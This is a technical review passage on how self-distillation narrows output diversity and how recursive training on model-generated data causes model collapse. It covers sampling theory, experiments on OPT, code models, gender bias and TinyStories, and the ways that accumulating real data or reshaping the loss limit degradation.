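Excess KL measures how much the mix of correct answers changes, but not which answers become more likely. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville argue in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (ICML 2026) that common solutions tend to gain probability at the expense of rare ones. A teacher with one correct solution in its prompt assigns higher probability to attempts that resemble that solution. If the solution comes from the model's own attempts, it is usually a common one, so an unusual but equally correct attempt receives less support.

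Their analysis assumes a frozen teacher and a loss made up of two parts: the reverse KL from student to teacher, averaged over demonstrations $d$, and $\beta$ times the reverse KL from student to original. The best student is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_d\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid d)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right)$$

The expectation measures how much the demonstrations raise the probability of answer $y$. It takes the place of the reward in the corresponding formula for RL with a KL penalty. The RL formula preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers, but demonstrations may support one answer more than the other and so change that ratio.

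Suppose the original model gives A four times as often as B, and both are correct. With A in its prompt, the teacher favours A over B by 8 to 1, and with B in its prompt, by 2 to 1. Each demonstration therefore doubles the relative probability of the solution it contains. If the demonstrations are the model's own correct answers, 80% of them are A. With $\beta = 0$, the best student favours A by

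$$8^{0.8} \times 2^{0.2} \approx 6.1$$

to 1. With $\beta = 1$ the ratio is 4.9 to 1, so the penalty weakens the effect but does not remove it. If the student became the new starting model and the demonstrations had the same effect again, the ratio at $\beta = 0$ would reach about 10 to 1 in the second round and 18 to 1 in the third.

Narrowing is not inevitable in this formula, since the ratio would stay at 4 to 1 if half of the demonstrations were A and half were B. But when Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained with varied demonstrations from other models, the students' solutions still lacked variety. One possible reason is that a real teacher follows familiar demonstrations more readily than unfamiliar ones, whereas the example treats them equally. Their experiments also used a teacher that changed during training, which the formula does not cover.

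The clearest experiment used a path-finding task. Each graph contained several chains of nodes, and all the nodes in a chain named the same kind of thing, such as birds or fruits. More than one chain led to a correct endpoint, and some correct paths were shorter and easier than others. After self-distillation, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had good pass@1 on graphs like those in training, but its 64 sampled answers used fewer kinds of chain than those from GRPO. The self-distilled model failed almost completely on graphs where the researchers had removed the chains leading to one of the correct endpoints. GRPO with an extra reward for variety did better on those graphs.

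On science questions, self-distillation raised pass@1 but lowered pass@16 relative to GRPO. The table gives averages over four subjects.

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

These questions are multiple-choice, so pass@16 is a poor measure of useful variety. A model that guessed at random among four options would score 99%. GRPO's higher pass@16 may therefore partly reflect less consistent guessing. The graph task is better evidence because a correct path is hard to guess.

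Token entropy, another common measure, does not always reflect a loss of variety. In the science experiments, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models despite their lower pass@16. The form of the feedback also affects entropy and accuracy. When Hübotter and colleagues added the student's original attempt to the teacher's prompt, alongside a correct solution and the test output, the student's token entropy fell from 0.38 to 0.23 and its accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%.

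SDFT's improvement in pass@k is compatible with these results. SDFT used expert demonstrations, and a method can raise pass@k above the original model's while still producing less varied outputs than GRPO does.

### Why the favourable and unfavourable results differ

When Wang and colleagues trained the original Qwen thinking model on programming alone, frozen-teacher SDPO raised its average on the eight other benchmarks from 64.1% to 67.2%, while GRPO raised it to 64.4%. Hübotter and colleagues also found that SDPO preserved other abilities at least as well as GRPO after training on a single programming task. The thinking model's large losses came from training on several tasks in sequence.

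SDFT did preserve skills over a sequence of three tasks, but it was compared with SFT there, so it may still forget more than GRPO. The two studies also used different student models, and SDFT's teacher had an expert's answer in its prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues' teacher had a solution that the model had written. The learning rate is another likely cause of the different results, given how strongly it affected SDFT in Thinking Machines' two-task experiment. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

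The theory that favours self-distillation describes a gentler method than SDPO. In Uemura and Suzuki's model, each hint lists only the essential steps of a solution chosen uniformly from all the correct ones. SDPO often puts a whole solution in the teacher's prompt, taken from the student's own successes, which over-represent common approaches. Uemura and Suzuki's theorem also requires the original model to reach every useful starting point for an essential step reasonably often. They show that if pretraining has covered too few of these points, self-distillation can produce a model that solves problems from the usual start but cannot finish them from an intermediate step.

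### Conditions for a KL target to preserve abilities

A KL target directly constrains a model only on the prompts where it is applied. In Wang and colleagues' sequence, the teacher scored only answers to the current task, so the loss did not measure any decline in mathematics during the tool-use stage. Prompts from earlier tasks are not always necessary, since the model trained with GRPO kept its earlier skills without them. But in Qiu's experiments, using frozen teachers on such prompts recovered most of the lost performance.

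The teacher must also behave like the original model on those prompts. To preserve variety, it must have similar accuracy and also give the different correct answers in similar proportions.

Finally, a developer who periodically replaces the teacher must keep the new teacher from absorbing the student's mistakes. Guo and colleagues' rule checks the reward on the current task and output length, but a student that had forgotten an earlier task could pass both checks. A safer rule for a sequence of tasks would also test earlier skills before each replacement and measure the student's divergence from a fixed copy of the original model on prompts that use those skills.

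## Language models trained on their predecessors' text

When a developer replaces a teacher with its own student, the student's mistakes become part of the next target. Researchers who work on model collapse study an extreme version, in which each new model trains on text from the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024), the founding paper on the subject, distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and usually vary much less.

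### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three sources of error, the main one being finite sampling. A dataset drawn from a model contains only some of what the model could have produced, so the next model isn't trained on the rest. This error shrinks to zero as the number of samples approaches infinity.

Error also arises when a model cannot represent the distribution of its training data. For example, a single bell curve cannot fit data with two peaks, no matter how much data there is. On its own, this error occurs only in the first generation, because the second model can represent exactly the distribution that the first one produced.

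The remaining source of error is imperfect training. Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss function or the optimiser can keep the model from matching the data distribution exactly, and this can happen again in every generation.

### How sampling removes rare events and variety

Suppose an event has a probability of 1%, and each model trains on 100 samples from the previous one. The chance that none of the 100 samples contains the event is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives the event a probability of zero, so the event cannot appear in any later dataset.

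On average, sampling leaves a rare event's probability unchanged. In the chains where the event survives the first round, its probability rises to an average of 1.6%, which offsets the chains that lose it and keeps the average over all chains at 1%. But a chain that loses the event can never regain it, while a chain where its probability has risen can still lose it later. Eventually 99% of chains lose the event, and in the other 1% it is the only event left. The founding study, published in *Nature*, proves that every such chain ends with a single repeated outcome, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse.

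How quickly a word disappears depends on how common it was in the original data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that a word with $\lambda$ occurrences in that data has at least a $1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$ probability of surviving $k$ generations. A word that occurs 100 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations. For a word that occurs once, a sharper version of their formula gives only about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations.

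Variety shrinks in a similar way when each model is a bell curve fitted to samples from the previous one. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean. Because that mean comes from the same $n$ samples, the estimate is on average $1 - 1/n$ times the true variance. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation, and after 100 generations it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original.

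Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes this bias, and both Shumailov's and Suresh's teams analyse that version. The variance averaged across chains then stays constant, but in each chain it still tends to zero with probability 1. After 100 generations, a typical chain has about 36% of its original variance, while a few chains whose variance has grown keep the average up. Each chain's mean also wanders, because every estimate of it is slightly off and later generations don't correct the error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes recursive training as a random walk whose steps get smaller as the number of samples grows.

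Suresh and colleagues conclude that this kind of forgetting takes a long time when there are many samples. With 10,000 samples per generation, maximum likelihood keeps 99% of the variance on average after 100 generations. Language models train on far more text, but many facts and phrases appear in it only a few times, so a large dataset protects common material much better than rare material.

These calculations describe models that only count. A neural network gives some probability to tokens it has not seen in a given context, and it generalises from similar contexts. A phrase that disappears from one dataset can therefore return in a later one. For the same reasons, the network can also produce text that the original data would never contain.

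### The OPT-125m experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models using OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. They divided the text into blocks of 64 tokens and fine-tuned the model on it. The fine-tuned model then wrote a 64-token continuation of every block, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued the process for nine generations, always taking the prompts from the original text. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

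Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 34 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning OPT-125m on real text lowered its perplexity on real test text from 115 to 34. Later models trained only on generated text had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher than that, which is an increase in loss of 0.46 to 0.60 nats per token. Fine-tuning on real text had reduced the loss by 1.22 nats per token, so the later models kept about half of that improvement or more.

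When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. But those models trained for ten passes instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

The change was easier to see in the generated text than in the perplexity figures. One prompt was about who designed medieval church towers. The first model continued with a muddled passage about revival architecture, and the next wrote about St Peter's Basilica in Rome and another in Buenos Aires. By generation 5 the continuation was a long list of languages, and by generation 9 it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

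The team also used the model trained on real text to score the text from later generations. Later generations produced more text to which this model assigned high probability, which fits the loss of rare events. They also produced more sequences that it would almost never have generated, so the later models had become more prone to new kinds of error as well as more predictable.

The team suspected that repetition was the cause, so it penalised repeated phrases during generation. This doubled perplexity compared with the original experiment.

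### One large step instead of steady decay

*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) took the values from the experiment's published charts and found that perplexity rose sharply within one generation and then levelled off. The sampling theory predicts instead that damage builds up over generations.

This may be partly because the team generated text with beam search, which favours likely continuations, instead of random sampling. Suppose a model continues a sentence one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time. A hundred random samples would almost certainly include both, but beam search would return the first every time. It can remove a minority continuation in a single generation, even with a larger dataset. The real prompts may have limited further decline, since they kept every generation writing about the original topics.

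The experiment was artificial in other ways. The model and corpus were small, nobody selected the better outputs, and in the main condition each synthetic dataset replaced all the earlier data. However, the team used real validation text to pick the best-performing model as the base for later generations, so they expect that collapse could be more severe in practice. They did not repeat the experiment with larger models trained from scratch, citing the carbon emissions it would cause.

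### Code models trained on their own code

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four models recursively for five rounds. In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, and the next model trained for 3,000 steps on 5,000 of them. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ when every generated program was eligible for training. Both benchmarks are sets of short programming problems with extra tests.

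| Model | HumanEval+ at start | After round 1 | After round 5 | MBPP+ at start | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1% | 9.2% | 7.3% | 29.4% | 17.2% | 1.9% |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4% | 16.5% | 10.4% | 49.2% | 29.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2% | 26.2% | 4.3% | 58.2% | 26.7% | 8.2% |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7% | 18.3% | 13.4% | 38.8% | 26.2% | 21.4% |

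Every model got much worse on both tests. Qwen2.5-Coder started with the highest scores and lost the most. The decline was worse on harder problems. On LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming competitions, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 23.8% to 3.3% after one round and to zero after five. The programs also became less reliable. In samples of 500, the share that ran, or failed only because a software package was missing, fell from 55.4% after the first round to 34.6% after the fifth.

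As in the *Nature* experiment, much of the damage came early. In six of the eight comparisons in the table, the first round caused more than 60% of the total loss. So one round of training on unfiltered code did serious harm, and later rounds added to it.

The study compares ways of filtering generated code, and no filter kept a model at its starting level. It does not compare generated code with human-written code under the same training, so the first-round losses could come partly from the fine-tuning itself. Training for 3,000 steps on a narrow dataset can make a model forget what it learned earlier, regardless of who wrote the data. Most of the results come from a single run, and HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so small differences between rounds or filters may be chance.

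*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) also found slowing decay in a different kind of chain, which passed a behavioural trait through ten generations of distillation. After a large drop at the first step, an internal measure of the trait kept 95.5% of its value per generation between generations one and five, and 98.5% between five and ten. The experiment used only three selected chains, so it does not show whether the trait would eventually disappear or level off.

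### Gender bias across generations

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, included a comparison with human text, which makes such losses easier to interpret. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 professional biographies from 28 occupations, then trained later models in each chain on synthetic biographies. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of each real biography, so on average about 48% of the text was still human. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

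In some chains, each model continued training from the previous model's weights. In others, training restarted from the same model each time, so errors could pass down only through the text.

To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between a person's real occupation and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation, they calculated the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, then took the root mean square of these differences. Higher values mean a larger gender gap. The table compares the fifth model in each chain, counting from the first model, which was trained on human text in every chain.

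| Training text after the first model | Starting weights | MMLU | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Previous model | 34.6% | 12.6 |
| Seeded | Previous model | 33.8% | 20.4 |
| Few-shot | Previous model | 26.9% | 13.9 |
| Seeded | Same model each time | 39.3% | 18.3 |
| Few-shot | Same model each time | 39.4% | 19.7 |

The first model scored 42.1% on MMLU and had a gender gap of 13.2 points. Repeated training on human biographies lowered the MMLU score almost as much as seeded synthetic text did, so most of the knowledge lost in the seeded chain reflects ordinary forgetting from repeated fine-tuning. Few-shot text, however, caused a substantial additional loss.

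The gender gap stayed between 11 and 13 points with human text, but rose with seeded synthetic text. For nurses, the model's accuracy was 8.8 points lower on men's biographies than on women's after the first round, and 42.8 points lower five rounds later. For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points. The model had strengthened associations already present in its training data.

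The restarted chains help separate the effects of text and weights. MMLU scores fell much less when training restarted each time, so carrying the weights forward caused much of the general damage. But the gender gap still grew, so synthetic text alone can pass on bias. In the seeded version, most of the increase came with the first synthetic dataset, which raised the gap to 17.5 points; after the fifth, it was 17.9. *SIGMA* (2026) makes the same separation and suggests that models whose weights are carried forward lose low-probability sequences by repeatedly imitating their own samples.

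The evidence is mixed for Proskurina and colleagues' claim that bias increases before collapse shows up on standard measures. In the seeded chain with carried-forward weights, the bias gap rose by 2.7 points after the first synthetic round, when the MMLU score had barely moved. But the largest jump, from 15.9 to 20.4, came only after MMLU had fallen by more than six points. In the corresponding few-shot chain, the gap peaked at 18.8 and then returned almost to its starting value while the model became less accurate.

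The team also notes that perplexity fell as bias grew, from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded chain. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the drop shows only that the synthetic text had become easier to predict. Similarly, in the code study, StarCoder2's training loss halved over five rounds while its programming scores kept falling. A falling loss on generated text is therefore poor evidence that a chain is not degrading. Testing on real text that the chain has never used gives better evidence.

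### What soft targets would and would not fix

The models in all these chains were trained on generated tokens. If each model learned from its predecessor's full distribution instead, a token with a probability of 1% would have a target of 0.01 every time its context appeared, so an unlucky draw could not eliminate it. With a flexible enough student and perfect training, each model would reproduce its predecessor in those contexts. A student that starts with its predecessor's weights would not change, because it already matches the target. The choice of target therefore matters most when each student starts from scratch or from an older checkpoint.

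Soft targets would not remove every effect of sampling, because the contexts still come from a finite amount of text. If no generated article mentions a rare topic, the student never trains on the teacher's probabilities for writing about it. The other two sources of error would also remain. A student too small to represent the teacher's distribution will still miss part of it, and imperfect training can still add an error in each generation.

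Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, show how this last error can accumulate without sampling. They study regression, fitting a function to $K$ training points. The method chooses the function with the smallest penalty, for example on sharp bends, among those whose mean squared error is at most $\epsilon$. That function's predictions at the training points then replace the labels, and the method fits a new function to them. The predictions are exact numbers, so no information is lost to random draws.

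The fitted function is a weighted sum of basis functions, some smooth and some more jagged. Let $z_k$ be the part of the labels that corresponds to basis function $k$. After $T$ rounds of fitting,

$$z_k^{(T)} = z_k^{(0)} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{d_k}{d_k + c_t}$$

where $d_k$ is a positive number that depends on the training inputs and the penalty, and $c_t$ is a positive number that depends on the error tolerance. Every factor is less than 1, so every part shrinks, but the parts with a small $d_k$ shrink faster. With a penalty on bends, these are the jagged ones.

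For example, suppose $c_t$ stays at 0.1. (In the real process it rises, because a fixed tolerance permits a larger relative error as the labels shrink.) The table shows how much of two parts remains:

| Rounds of fitting | Part with $d_k = 1$ | Part with $d_k = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 3% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.1% |

With each round, the function has fewer usable parts. At first this can help by removing noise in the labels, which often appears as jagged detail. Later rounds remove real structure too, and the function underfits. Once the labels are so small that a function equal to zero everywhere fits them within the error tolerance, the method chooses that function in every later round. In one of the paper's examples, with 11 noisy points from a sine curve, the fit improved at first, then became too flat, and collapsed after four rounds.

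Mobahi and colleagues also give a lower limit on how long the process can continue. Let $r$ be the size of the original labels divided by the size of the permitted error, $\lVert y_0 \rVert / \sqrt{K\epsilon}$, and let $\kappa$ be the largest $d_k$ divided by the smallest. The process can continue for at least $(r-1)/\kappa$ rounds. If $r$ is 10 and $\kappa$ is 3, that guarantees three rounds. If the error tolerance were zero, each function would match its labels perfectly, so every round would produce the same function. In this setting, the decline therefore comes from repeated imperfect fitting rather than from reuse of a model's predictions alone.

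The team found the same rise and fall in neural networks that classify images. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 image categories, and used each network's predicted probabilities as the next one's targets for more than ten rounds. Accuracy on new images improved, then declined. Accuracy on the original training labels fell as the rounds continued. The theory covers squared error, but the team saw similar results with cross-entropy, the loss normally used for language models.

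These experiments show that soft targets do not guarantee stability over many generations. They only partly apply to language models, because every round used the same real images. A language model in a recursive loop also generates the contexts for its successor, which gives errors another way to spread. The self-distilled model that collapsed during its third task also had soft targets, but its tasks changed and its teacher was given worked solutions, so its collapse does not isolate the effect of recursion.

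No published experiment appears to have compared hard and soft targets over several generations of language models. A fair test would start every student from the same base model and train it on its predecessor's text. The two conditions would differ only in whether the target at each position was the sampled token or the predecessor's full distribution. The test would also need a chain of models trained repeatedly on human text, to separate the effects of recursion from ordinary forgetting.

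## Keeping real data in the loop

Models degraded most in recursive experiments where each synthetic dataset replaced all the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with accumulation, in which each new dataset is added to all the earlier ones, including the original. Error kept growing under replacement, but under accumulation it stayed bounded in the paper's theory and in most of its experiments, even though the original data made up a shrinking share of the total.

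### Why the error stays bounded

The theory covers linear regression. Each real label is a weighted sum of $d$ input features, with true weights $w^*$, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The first model fits its weights to $T$ real examples. Each model then generates new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, for the next model to train on.

Let $a_i$ be the error that the noise in dataset $i$ adds to the fitted weights. These errors are unrelated to one another, and each has the same expected squared size:

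$$e = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

Under replacement, generation $n$ copies the weights of generation $n-1$ and adds its own error $a_n$, so $\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + a_n$. After $n$ generations, the expected squared error is $n \times e$.

Under accumulation, generation $n$ fits $n$ datasets of equal size with the same inputs. Its weights are therefore the average of the weights that would fit each dataset separately. Dataset $i$ alone would give $\hat w_{i-1} + a_i$, where $\hat w_0$ is the true $w^*$, so

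$$n \hat w_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat w_{i-1} + a_i)$$

The first $n-1$ terms add up to $(n-1)\hat w_{n-1}$. Adding the last term and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{a_n}{n}$$

The error from generation $i$ now counts only $1/i$ as much, and its square only $1/i^2$. The total is

$$e\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,e \approx 1.645\,e$$

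The table gives the error as a multiple of $e$, the first generation's error.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The middle column controls for the amount of data, since accumulation also gives later models more to train on. In this column, generation $i$ trains on $i$ times as much text as the first, all of it from the latest model. The noise from generation $i$ then contributes $1/i$, instead of $1/i^2$ under accumulation, and the sum of these terms grows slowly but without limit. Keeping the old data therefore does more than increase the amount of training text.

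Accumulating data makes each new step smaller but doesn't undo earlier mistakes. On average $\hat w_n$ equals $\hat w_{n-1}$, so nothing draws the hundredth model back towards the true weights.

In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for a bell curve fitted repeatedly to its own samples. With 100 samples per generation, their formula gives a long-run expected variance of 98.4% of the original.

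### Small language models and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small GPT-2 and Llama 2 models on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data here are therefore original but not human-written. They trained each generation's model from scratch, and each model generated a new dataset as large as the original. The table shows the loss on held-out original stories, in nats per token. The models sampled at temperature 1 unless the table gives another value.

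| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Replacing the data each generation raised GPT-2's loss by generation 10 to 2.91 at temperature 1 and 9.85 at temperature 0.3. When the purely synthetic dataset grew to the size of the accumulated one, the loss at generation 4 was 2.18, so the extra data explains about a third of the gap between replacement and accumulation.

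The lower loss under accumulation doesn't show that the synthetic stories were as good as the originals, because the fourth model also trained for four times as many steps as the first. With a fifth of the data, training GPT-2 for three passes over the original stories instead of one cut its loss from 2.56 to 1.99. One pass over the same stories plus three generations of synthetic ones cut it only to 2.28, despite more training steps.

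Accumulation worked less well for images. The team trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, on photographs of celebrities. Under replacement, the networks ended up generating a single kind of face. Under accumulation, the error still rose, but much more slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The networks could still reconstruct glasses and hats when given photographs that contained them, so they could still represent these details even though they had stopped generating them. Keeping the original photographs guarantees that glasses remain in the training set, but their share falls with each generation of images that lacks them.

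### A fixed training budget

Accumulation takes more compute with each generation, since the hundredth model trains on 100 times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a version in which all data accumulate but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. They tried it on bell curves, density estimation, linear regression, language-model pretraining and instruction fine-tuning. In all five settings, the error was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

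The plateau is easier to understand in a simple case where each model estimates the mean of a bell curve of known width. Each estimate contains the full noise of that model's limited sample, but each new model's output makes up a smaller share of the pool than the last, so the pool's average moves in shrinking steps. For large samples, the squared error eventually levels off at about 2.9 times the first generation's, compared with 1.645 times for full accumulation.

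Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of helpful answers. Over ten generations, the loss rose under replacement but not under full accumulation. This extends the evidence to models hundreds of times larger than the TinyStories models.

They then mixed real and synthetic answers in different amounts to compare the effects of the number of real examples and their share of the data. Both mattered, but the number alone explained more of the variation in loss (an $R^2$ of 0.59, against 0.34 for the share). With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones helped. With more real examples, synthetic data almost always made the model worse, and removing the synthetic data sometimes helped more than doubling the real data. These mixtures came from a single generation, so they don't measure the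 effect of synthetic text over a long chain of generations.

### When more data stops helping

A bounded error can still be a problem if it stops falling as datasets grow. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) study linear regression in which a constant share $p$ of the data is synthetic. The synthetic labels come from slightly wrong weights, and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between those weights' predictions and the true weights' predictions.

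With unlimited data, the fit settles on a blend of $1-p$ parts true weights and $p$ parts wrong ones. Its predictions are off by $p$ times the original difference, which makes the squared error $p^2c^2$. With $n$ examples in total, and $n$ much larger than $d$,

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

More data reduce only the first term. For $\sigma^2 = 1$, $d = 100$ and $c^2 = 1$:

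| Synthetic share | Error that remains with unlimited data | Dataset size at which the two terms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 100 million |

Dohmatob and colleagues stress that even one synthetic example in 1,000 can cause collapse. That is correct by their definition, but the table suggests that the effect of such a small share could go unnoticed until the dataset is very large.

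They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on mixtures of simple stories and text from another GPT-2. With moderate amounts of synthetic text, the model improved more slowly as the number of training tokens grew. They expect an eventual plateau, but observed only the slowdown in this experiment.

This theory and the accumulation theorem are compatible because they hold different things constant. In the accumulation theorem, more data per generation makes every model more accurate, including those that generate the synthetic labels, so the error keeps falling. A lasting error floor requires a flaw that more data cannot fix, which could come from a generator that is too small or a sampling method that favours likely text.

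Dohmatob and colleagues found that one way to remove the floor is to keep relabelling the synthetic examples with the latest model while a constant share of the data stays real. But in their simulations, this did worse than training on the real examples alone.

### One curve, different verdicts

Much of the argument over whether accumulation "avoids collapse" depends on the definition. In the regression theorem, error rises from $e$ to at most $1.645e$ and levels off. Three of the definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues collected give these verdicts on that one curve:

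| Definition of collapse | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Any rise in error on real data | Collapse, because the error ends up to 65% higher |
| Error that grows without limit | No collapse |
| Extra data no longer help at the expected rate | No collapse, because a larger $T$ still cuts the error at the same rate |

Alemohammad and colleagues ran the image-generator experiment described at the start, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues disputed their conclusion. These two groups, too, were split between the first two definitions.

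A definition can also obscure the cause of a failure. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in the founding paper's proof for bell curves, the error grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because the variance shrinks, so a remedy that only preserved variety would not stop that growth.

They themselves forecast that error will not rise catastrophically or without limit, because developers keep their real data and add to it. They do expect models to lose some rare material, and they consider the effect on scaling unsettled. Schaeffer also co-wrote both accumulation studies, so this is not an outside assessment of them, but the forecast still includes the kind of loss that appeared in the celebrity photographs.

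### How much data is enough

A chain can avoid unlimited error without keeping any real data after the first generation, if its synthetic datasets grow fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* works this out for models with a fixed set of parameters. Take the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, a first dataset of $n$ real samples, and later synthetic datasets of $c_1n$, $c_2n$ and so on. The expected squared error tends to

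$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{c_t}\right)$$

With constant or linearly growing datasets, the sum is infinite. If the datasets double each time, the sum equals 1, and the error never exceeds twice that of the first model. In general, the datasets must grow faster than linearly to keep the error bounded, and faster still if the fitting method is biased. Doubling is hard to sustain, since after 30 doublings the dataset is about a billion times its original size.

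The same random walk is a reason to be cautious about short experiments. If the second dataset is as large as the first, the second estimate has a 35% chance of being closer to the truth than the first, purely by luck.

Fresh real data in every round have a different effect, because they pull the model back, as a frozen teacher does. Suppose each round has $N$ samples and a share $r$ of them is new real data. The real samples shrink the previous deviation by a factor of $1-r$, while sampling adds noise of variance $1/N$. In the long run the squared error $V$ satisfies $V = (1-r)^2V + 1/N$, so

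$$V = \frac{1}{N\,r\,(2-r)}$$

The table applies this to rounds of 10,000 samples. The typical error is the square root of $V$, measured in standard deviations of the real data.

| Real samples per round | Typical error in the mean | Rounds needed to halve a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 69 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 6,931 |

Even one real sample in 10,000 keeps the error bounded, but the resulting model is poor and recovers very slowly. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves a broader result for repeatedly fitting a bell curve to unlabelled mixtures of real and generated samples. The process avoids collapse if the real share stays at any constant above zero or shrinks slowly enough over the generations. The paper also finds that the estimated mean converges more slowly as the real share approaches zero.

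In June 2026, Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reported that even tiny amounts of human data may stop AI from degrading itself. The closest match in the research literature is a theorem from Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*. It covers exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes bell curves and the Poisson distribution for counts. Suppose every round adds $m$ samples from an outside source $q$ to a large number of samples from the model $f_\theta$. If training is by maximum likelihood, the probability of finding the model at parameters $\theta$ in the long run is proportional to

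$$e^{-2m\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, f_\theta)}$$

provided these values have a finite total. Models far from the outside source in forward KL are therefore unlikely. The number of self-generated samples does not appear in the formula. More of them reduce the sampling noise in each round, but they also dilute the outside data, and the two effects cancel.

Jangjoo and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of the Ising model, a physics model of units that point up or down. Without outside data, the simplest version always ended with every unit pointing the same way. Adding one outside data point to the 50 self-generated ones in each round prevented that.

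The factor $2m$ also limits what the theorem guarantees. With one outside sample per round, the model avoids total collapse but is not accurate. It stays about as uncertain as an estimate from two samples, which agrees with the last row of the table. Jangjoo and colleagues also caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than this classical theory assumes.

Other guarantees require more real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) models retraining as a random process and proves that it settles into a stable region if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold.

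### Ignoring tokens the model already predicts

Developers who cannot separate real from synthetic text can change the loss function instead. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) proposed truncated cross-entropy. It sets the loss to zero for any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9, and leaves the loss for other tokens unchanged. The idea is that models are unusually confident about text they wrote themselves, so the rule mostly skips synthetic tokens.

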